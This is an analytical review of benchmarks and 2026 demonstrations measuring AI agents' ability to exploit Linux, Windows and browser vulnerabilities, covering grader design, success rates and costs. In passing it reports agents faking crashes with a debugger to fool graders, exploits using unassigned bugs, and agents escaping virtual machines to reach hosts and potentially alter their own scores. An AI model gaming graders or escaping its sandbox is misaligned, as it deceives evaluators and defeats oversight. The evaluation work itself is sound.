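| Control of execution | Make the kernel jump to an address the grader chose | Looks for that address in the kernel's error log | 6, Linux |
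| Heap read | Report a random number hidden in kernel memory | Compares the two numbers | 6, Linux |
| Heap write | Put a given value into a monitored block of memory | Inspects the block | 4, Linux |
| Write to any address | Put a given value at a given kernel address | Reads the address with a debugger | 20, Windows |

Jang and colleagues chose the write task for Windows because an attacker can usually use such a write to gain administrator rights there without another primitive.

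The agent's Linux programs run from an ordinary account. In one version of the test, the agent gets a description of the bug, the patch and the goal. In the other, it also gets a proof of concept (PoC). It has a fixed set of tools for compiling and running programs, debugging the kernel and reading the code, but it can't use a normal shell or search the web. A session ends after 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. The agent can submit many times within a session, and one success is enough.

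### Testing the grader

The grader checks the kernel's memory or its error log, so an agent can't pass by printing a success message. The random values change at each Linux boot, and the grader picks a new address and value for every Windows task.

Jang and colleagues tested the Linux grader on 108 cases, three times each. Four cases were working exploits, one for each Linux primitive. Most of the others were either simulated faults, such as timeouts and cut-off output, or programs that did nothing, printed a false claim of success or only triggered the bug. All 324 runs gave the expected result.

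This is good evidence that the Linux grader rarely accepts a failed attempt. It is weaker evidence that the grader accepts every real success, because the test included only four, and the grader might still reject an unusual exploit. The test didn't cover the Windows grader, which is also worth testing because agents in the Windows tasks can use a live kernel debugger, and agents in Pu and colleagues' study sometimes used a debugger to fake a crash. KEX-bench screens the debugger commands, but Jang and colleagues don't report trying to bypass the screening.

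The grader also can't identify which bug an agent used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a large OpenAI project in which 20 of the first 200 exploits reported by agents used a bug other than the assigned one. This may be rarer in KEX-bench, where agents have the patch to guide them, but some of its successes could also rely on a different bug.

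### From a crash to control

The eight models ran in three agent programs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The table shows the six best of the eleven combinations of model and program. An agent "triggered" a bug if it caused a kernel error or a KASAN report, or if it solved the task.

| Agent program and model | Linux bugs triggered, no PoC (25) | Linux solved, no PoC (25) | Linux solved, with PoC (25) | Windows solved, no PoC (20) | Windows solved, with PoC (20) |
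|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The other five combinations solved nothing without a PoC. With one, they solved at most two Linux tasks and no Windows tasks.

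Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 21 of the 25 Linux bugs (84%) without a PoC, well above the 56% that Pu and colleagues measured with an older model on different bugs. It gained the required control in only 14 cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex each triggered 17 bugs but gained control in only five and three cases, respectively. A benchmark that tested only for crashes would have placed GPT-5.4 fairly close to Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 solved almost three times as many tasks.

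Some of that difference may come from persistence. GPT-5.4 stopped before its tool calls ran out in 16 of its 20 Linux failures without a PoC, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in all 22 of its failures. Opus 4.6 stopped early in only two of 11. The crash figures are therefore probably a better measure of what GPT-5.4 understood than the success figures, and an attacker who kept telling it to continue might get better results.

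In one task, Opus 4.6 learned to trigger a bug reliably but failed to leak the kernel's address through it. The bug was CVE-2023-4004, a use-after-free in the Linux networking code. The agent worked out part of how the kernel was reusing the freed memory, but it looked for the address in the wrong kind of object and had given no correct answer when its 200 calls ran out. No combination solved this task, even with a PoC.

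### How much a PoC gives away

Across all eleven combinations, providing a PoC raised the success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 23 Linux tasks with a PoC, up from 14 without one.

Without PoCs, Opus 4.6 failed 11 Linux tasks, but it had triggered the bug in seven of them. With PoCs it failed only two Linux tasks, so it must have solved at least five of those seven. Not having to find a trigger therefore can't be the main reason it improved. A second attempt would have solved some of these tasks anyway, but the PoCs probably also helped with the work that follows triggering the bug. Jang and colleagues write that PoCs can reveal which kernel objects matter and in what order the kernel should allocate them.

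That makes the 23 out of 25 less alarming than it looks. In ExploitGym, where the kernel PoCs only trigger the bug, the same model exploited one of 193. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits by itself. ExploitGym is harder in other ways too, but a model that can produce single primitives from a helpful PoC may still be far from able to break into a machine.

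*PrimSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, reports similar percentages for a system of cooperating agents that combines primitives for Linux bugs. On 16 bugs, the system had a success rate of 82.4% with a public PoC and 61.3% without one. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of bugs out of 16, so the measure must count something other than bugs solved. This makes the scores hard to compare with KEX-bench's, and they shouldn't be ranked together.

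### Why the results don't show that Windows is harder

Without a PoC, the best combination solved 56% of the Linux tasks and 5% of the Windows tasks. Jang and colleagues are right to reject this gap as evidence that Windows is better protected, because almost everything else differs between the two sets of tasks too.

All of the Windows tasks but none of the Linux tasks require a write to an exact address. An agent on Linux can get credit for learning a single address, which gives an attacker much less than such a write. Agents can read the Linux source code, but on Windows they have to reconstruct the program's logic from the compiled files. They also use different debugging tools, work with two virtual machines instead of one, and have a different limit on tool calls.

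Agents had trouble on Windows well before the write. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex each crashed the Windows kernel on about five of the 20 tasks without a PoC, compared with at least 17 of 25 on Linux. The missing source code could explain much of this gap, since a bug is harder to find from a patch without it. Linux tasks with the same write goal would isolate the effect of the goal, and giving agents only the compiled Linux kernel would show how much the source code helps.

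Jang and colleagues reran five Windows tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed after long attempts, raising the limit from 300 calls to 600 and instructing the model to keep going. It solved one, at call 317. The other four were still unsolved at 600 calls, so the original limit was probably not the main obstacle for these bugs.

### Luck and agent software

The main results come from one session per task. GPT-5.4's total of 12 Linux tasks with PoCs was fairly good for the model, which ranged from eight to 13 in the five repeated runs described earlier. Its total of seven on Windows was higher than in all five later runs, which ranged from three to six despite more detailed instructions.

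This is enough to make several of the rankings uncertain. GPT-5.4 solved seven Windows tasks, which is no real evidence that it is worse than Opus 4.6, which solved eight, or better than Sonnet 4.6, which solved five or six. But Opus 4.6 solved 23 Linux tasks, so far above GPT-5.4's range that luck is an unlikely explanation.

The agent program can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks with PoCs in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, with the same prompt, tools and limit. It solved ten tasks only in Claude Code and one only in OpenCode, a split that chance would produce about 1% of the time. The nine-task difference is larger than the four-task difference between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

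On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode's agent made about twice as many tool calls as Claude Code and ran its programs 160 times, against 48 for Claude Code. But it asked for a final check on only five of the ten, and it used up its calls on six. It did worst on address leaks, solving none of the nine, while Claude Code solved six. Jang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code was better at turning its experimental results into something the grader could check, though they looked for this explanation only after seeing the scores.

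On Windows with PoCs, the order reversed slightly, with five successes in Claude Code and six in OpenCode. So better software doesn't improve results by a fixed amount. KEX-bench also can't fully separate differences between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from differences between their software, because each model ran only in its own developer's program.

### The missing models

KEX-bench was out of date when it appeared because it didn't include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the top two models on ExploitGym's kernel tasks in May, or Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4 on those tasks that GPT-5.4 is a particularly poor guide to its successors.

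No developer seems to have published KEX-bench scores for these newer models, but other results suggest that they would do far better. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports that an unreleased model produced exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, each giving an ordinary user full administrator rights. Enter.co's *OpenAI* gives a figure of 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

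According to Help Net Security, the unreleased model's agents had first reproduced 1,724 bugs, so at least 55% of these led to a complete exploit. The true share is probably higher, because the agents tried only the most promising bugs and some of the 1,724 may have been duplicates. The agents worked against a desktop Linux system with its standard defences turned on. Opus 4.6 got from a trigger to a single primitive in 14 of 21 cases. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because OpenAI's agents had chosen code that ordinary users could reach and had a budget of over a million dollars. Still, the OpenAI result is a reason not to treat KEX-bench's gap between crashing a kernel and controlling it as a lasting limit on AI.

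### Can an agent build the tasks?

In the task-building experiment, Jang and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 complete Linux exploits from Google's public collection. The agent had to turn each one into a task with a single primitive as its goal. An attempt counted only if the agent's program passed the real grader, whatever the agent claimed in its comments or summaries.

People had made 20 tasks from the 16 bugs in this experiment. The agent made 16 tasks that passed from ten of the bugs, and none from the other six. Only nine of its tasks matched ones that people had made.

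| Primitive | Made by people | Matched by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Address leak | 7 | 4 |
| Control of execution | 5 | 3 |
| Heap read | 4 | 1 |
| Heap write | 4 | 1 |

The agent did somewhat better than the 45% match rate suggests. Its other seven tasks also passed the grader, and Jang and colleagues consider them candidates for a larger benchmark. If all seven proved suitable, the combined set from people and the agent would contain 27 tasks instead of 20.

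When the agent failed, it had often chosen the wrong goal. Triggering the bugs was rarely the problem, since the published exploits already did that. A full exploit uses several primitives to gain administrator rights, and some are much easier than others to isolate and check. The agent tended to commit to one without comparing the alternatives. For CVE-2024-26581, people had chosen a heap read and a heap write, but the agent tried to control execution and never passed a check. For CVE-2024-0193, it made a valid address leak, but people thought a heap read was the clearer test.

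The agent also mistook partial progress for success. For CVE-2023-4623, its program made the kernel fail, but at a different address from the one the grader had chosen. For CVE-2024-1085, it completed the heap read but didn't adapt it to the other two goals that people had found in the same bug. Delegation also caused problems. The main agent assigned CVE-2024-26809 to a helper agent as an address-leak task, although people had picked heap goals for it, and the helper spent most of its effort on timing without reaching a check. For one bug, the software environment failed to build, so it is hard to tell whether the agent could have done the rest.

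Jang and colleagues propose that an agent first list every possible primitive for a bug, estimate how hard each would be to reach and check, and then try the easiest credible one. This would probably prevent some wasted attempts, but it could also fill a benchmark with easy tasks. The agent matched only two of the eight heap tasks, so a benchmark that relied on it would have lost most of a category that people thought worth testing.

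A more basic problem is selection, because every task the agent completes is one that Opus 4.6 can already solve when it has the full exploit. The tasks it can't complete may be the most useful for distinguishing later models. People can keep a hard task because they know from the published exploit that it is possible, but an automatic pipeline would discard it.

### What a checked kernel task costs

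Jang and colleagues don't give the cost of the agent's work or the hours that people spent. The 87 cents per task for *SEC-bench* (2025) is a poor guide to that cost, because its agents had an easier job. Their goal was fixed in advance, a sanitizer reported whether the crash happened, and a manager agent sent back work that fell short. Building a task about control over a kernel requires deciding which kind of control to test, and then making a grader that can detect it.

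The agent in this experiment didn't have to make the grader, since Jang and colleagues had already built one for each Linux primitive. Grader construction may be harder to automate safely. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system in which agents write both an exploit and the script that checks it, and another agent looks for weaknesses in the script and requests improvements. This is a sensible precaution, but the agents could still agree on a check that is too easy to pass. In KEX-bench, people tested the Linux grader against 104 cases that should fail, and the work that went into it is spread over all 25 Linux tasks.

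Agents are therefore likely to reduce the cost of programming more than the cost of deciding what to test and making sure the test is fair. They also needed published exploits to work from, which are scarce and may already be in a model's training data. OpenAI's October run suggests a way around this shortage. It produced exploits for $1,279 each, including the search for the bugs. If an exploit stays private until the test is over, it proves that the task is possible without giving models the answer. At that price, exploits for 100 new tasks would cost about $128,000, not including the cost of building the environments or checking that each exploit used the right bug.

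## April to November 2026: demonstrations outside the public benchmarks

The public benchmarks use old software with known bugs, whereas OpenAI's October run attacked the newest Linux kernel. Anthropic and several security companies have also tested models on recent or current software. These demonstrations can last for days and can reveal previously unknown bugs. But the people who run them choose the target, the budget and which successes to publish, and often nobody else can check the results.

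### Anthropic's Firefox test

Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a month before ExploitGym came out. The best-known result concerns SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of bugs in the version used by Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 turned these bugs into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working with, but didn't complete an exploit.

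A blog post, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), gives the missing denominator. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts at each, and it succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%. The successes came from at least 37 categories and can't be 181 different bugs. The model may have used fewer than 37 bugs, because every attempt ran the same outdated engine with all the bugs in it, so an agent that started from a useless crash could switch to a better one, as agents often did in ExploitGym.

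The test program imitated the Firefox process that handles web pages, but without its sandbox or the browser's other layers of defence. It therefore tested about the same stage of an attack as the V8 benchmarks.

Opus 4.6 was tested less formally than Mythos Preview, but that is very unlikely to explain a rise in success rate from under 1% to 72%. The rise does overstate the improvement in skill, because an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. With five steps, a model that completes each one 35% of the time succeeds overall about 0.5% of the time, while one that completes each 94% of the time succeeds about 73% of the time. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found the practical gain in finding bugs less clear. Seven months is a big advance, though it sounds much less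 dramatic than a rise from two exploits to 181.

### Mythos Preview against kernels

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory bugs reported in Linux in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to gain administrator rights with each. More than half of these attempts succeeded without human help.

In ExploitGym, the same model exploited only 12 of 193 kernel bugs. Conditions were easier in Anthropic's test because the model chose its own targets and could combine bugs, and it also seems to have had more time. One of the two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail cost under $2,000 and may have taken most of a day, whereas ExploitGym allowed two hours. Both exploits need special networking privileges, which most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users.

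Some of the answers were public, and in a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains its success, because it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown bugs. This is good evidence of the model's general ability, but it doesn't show how many of the 40 attempts would have succeeded without the walkthroughs.

In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two to four new Linux vulnerabilities into a working attack. All of these attacks started from an account on the machine. The model also found many bugs that someone could trigger over a network, but couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to Linux's layered defences. None of the public kernel benchmarks tests remote attacks, so they couldn't have shown this.

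FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, was easier. After a single request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD kernel and wrote an exploit for it. The exploit let an attacker without an account take full control, over the internet, of any machine running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues say that their exploits for new bugs worked with all defences on, but that means little here because FreeBSD doesn't randomise the kernel's location and the faulty function had no stack canary. A separate security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit this bug with human guidance, which confirms that the bug is exploitable and suggests that the older model wasn't so far behind.

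Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without source code. The model produced eight complete attacks that took an ordinary user to SYSTEM, the highest privilege level. With similar information in KEX-bench, Opus 4.6 achieved a controlled write on only one of 20 Windows bugs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 38% of the patches even though it had to do more, so the low Windows scores in KEX-bench were probably out of date before publication.

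### What outsiders could check in April

The most striking claims in Anthropic's assessment are also the hardest to check. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited bugs in every major browser, and that in one case it combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer and the operating system's sandbox. In another, a web page let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel. This covers nearly all of the path that tests on a JavaScript engine leave out. The model found the first exploit primitives by itself, but researchers then worked with it to build the rest of the attack on the kernel.

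Over 99% of the bugs still had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. When Anthropic releases a file, anyone can check that its hash matches the one published in April, which proves that the company had the file then. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash what the file contains, and Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that the files could be empty.

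Anthropic hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's bug reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is reassuring about the reports, but rating a bug's severity doesn't test an exploit. The sample may also be unrepresentative of the thousands of remaining reports, since Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review first.

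Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* describes a better check, because the evidence came from Mozilla, which makes the software. Mozilla's Bobby Holley concluded from the 271 flaws that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". That was apparently still some way off, because Mozilla had accepted 81 more high-severity flaws by November. They were found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in code that several generations of AI models had already searched, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

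Mozilla has little reason to flatter the companies by accepting false reports about its own browser. But its numbers are about finding bugs, and don't establish how many of the 271 or the 81 an attacker could use or a model could exploit by itself.

### OpenAI's Linux run

GPT-6 Cyber was also used in the October Linux run, which targeted the latest kernel on an ordinary desktop version of Linux. OpenAI published the results on November 4 and released the model to some approved customers the next day, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

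One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each bug in a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that mistaken analysis explained only 3% of the failures.

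Other agents then tried to exploit the most promising bugs with standard defences on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full administrator (root) rights. Some exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The cost of $1,279 per vulnerability covers only API credits, not the pay of the people who built the system and reviewed its work.

In the early run where agents claimed 200 root exploits, the 20 that used the wrong bug did gain root access, so a simple check for root would have missed the problem that the reviewers caught. OpenAI responded by tightening the agents' instructions and adding a separate check of which bug each exploit uses. The 10% share of exploits that used the wrong bug is much lower than in ExploitGym, where 43% of the flags that GPT-5.5 captured came through some other bug. A likely reason is that ExploitGym's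 old kernels and programs contain many more easy bugs than the latest Linux.

OpenAI's own researchers reviewed every exploit, but outsiders also found many of the same bugs. By the end of the ten-day project, Linux's developers had already patched 61 of the 948 bugs, and people were publicly discussing another 299. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the number of previously unknown bugs as 588, which is the remainder. The outside discoveries are good evidence that the bugs are real, though they don't test whether the exploits work.

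TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing". The timing supports this, but is little reason to doubt the numbers. OpenAI had sent the kernel's developers 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, by early November, and many false reports would have quickly embarrassed the company.

### Better model or bigger budget?

OpenAI had used the same system with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It also tried the system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, where the kernel has stronger defences and fewer parts an attacker can reach.

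| Run | Root exploits for distinct bugs | API credits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, October | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,279 |
| kernelCTF trial | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many bugs as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the October run cost 2.4 times as much, so exploits per dollar rose 2.4-fold. That is probably a fairer measure, although it could understate the improvement. A better model finds more bugs worth testing, which raises the cost, and the last bugs in any search tend to cost more than the first.

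The kernelCTF trial is in some ways the more impressive result. It produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours, while Google's programme had accepted 26 exploits for new bugs from all entrants in 2026. The cost per exploit was only 23% higher than on the desktop system. But the trial was small, and the cost would probably have risen as the easier bugs ran out. Google also hadn't accepted the 21 exploits, so OpenAI's estimate that they would earn about $1.5 million is hypothetical.

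OpenAI's larger estimate is even more hypothetical. It multiplies the 948 exploits by prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 from two hacking contests, for a total of $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Nobody would pay those prices for 948 exploits at once, and the price of Linux root exploits should fall if they cost $1,279 to make.

In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers also found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside kernel experts they consulted had seen before. A benchmark that only checks for a flag would have missed this, because it gives the same credit for a new technique as for one copied from a write-up. The novelty of these techniques makes memorisation a much less plausible explanation for the exploits that use them.

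In another OpenAI test, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers, Help Net Security reports. Kernel benchmarks usually keep the target in a virtual machine and the grader outside it, so a model that can escape could in principle read the flag or change its own score. Benchmark builders will need to put the grader on a different computer.

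### How much help the models needed

Benchmarks normally allow no human help, so a model that needs one hint scores zero, the same as a model that needs a week of coaching, even though the model that needs one hint is far more useful to an attacker. In Calif's browser project, for example, Claude got past its obstacle after a hint of a few words.

Two trials against Chrome by the security company Hacktron give a rough idea of how this need for help may be changing. In the first, a person spent about 20 hours helping Claude Opus. In the second, GPT-5.6 needed only limited nudges. This is weak evidence that newer models need less help, because each trial is a single case, the models come from different companies, and whoever ran the second trial could use what Hacktron had learned from the first. A much better test would be to give several people the same bug and measure how long each person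 has to help each model.

STAR Labs, another security company, published an exploit in July that shows the opposite problem to Anthropic's hashes. The exploit takes an ordinary user to root on CentOS Stream 9, a version of Linux, through a race condition in the kernel's networking code. It needs user namespaces and works only on the specific kernel build it was written for. The researcher Lee Jia Jie reported that it succeeded in all ten of his tests, in between nine and 111 seconds. (Ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.)

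The full code is public, so anyone with the right system can check the exploit. Lee said AI helped him find the bug, write a proof of concept (PoC) and make the race easier to win, but that it had "many blind spots" and still needed human judgement. The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) points out that without the model's name, the prompts or a record of the conversation, nobody can separate the AI's work from Lee's. Pu and colleagues' agents struggled with kernel races, so it would be useful to know how much of this one the AI solved.

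### Should demonstrations replace benchmarks?

There is a fairly strong case for using demonstrations to measure exploitation ability. ExploitBench lasted about four months before GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and the benchmark's answers may be in the training data of every later model. A model can't have memorised a bug that nobody knew about, which is why Carlini and colleagues turned from benchmarks to new bugs. Demonstrations also have no fixed maximum score. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol trained for security work. Those scores suggest steady progress, and it would be hard to guess from them alone that the newer model could produce hundreds of root exploits for the latest version of Linux.

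The October run is the more useful result for someone who runs Linux servers, because it supports a more specific warning than any benchmark score does. OpenAI's researchers warn that an ordinary account on an unpatched system should count as "functionally equivalent to root access" if the attacker has enough resources.

A count of successes can give a very different impression of a model than its success rate does. In Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, where Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had taken control of none. Mythos Preview had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points, so it succeeded about once in 700 tries.

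Costs have the same problem. In a run that cost under $50, Mythos Preview found an old bug that can crash computers running OpenBSD, another operating system. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, and Carlini and colleagues note that this was one of a thousand runs, which cost almost $20,000 altogether and found several dozen other bugs.

Demonstrations are also hard to repeat. Once the developers have patched the bugs, the next model is tested on a different kernel. OpenAI could save a copy of the October kernel and run later models on it, but this would work only until the bug reports entered those models' training data. So far nobody has published a fair comparison with other companies' models, which would require the same system, budget and instructions for each. Even a flawed benchmark is better for choosing between two models than two impressive demonstrations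 with different budgets.

Some of Anthropic's tests already combine the two kinds of evidence. The Firefox test began as a search for new bugs and became a benchmark with 50 starting points and five attempts at each. The Windows test had 21 patches, so its eight successes can be judged against a known total.

A denominator is harder to find in a search for new bugs, because nobody knows how many the kernel contains. One could estimate it from the bugs that other people find. OpenAI's run found 360 bugs that outsiders had patched or were discussing by the time it ended. Suppose outsiders knew of 600 such bugs in the code that the agents searched. The agents would then have found 60% of them, and if they did equally well on the bugs nobody else knew about, their 948 would imply a total of about 1,580. This estimate would be too low if the agents and the outsiders tend to find the same easy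 bugs, and worthless if the agents had seen the outsiders' reports. But it would give a rough idea of how many root exploits remain to be found.
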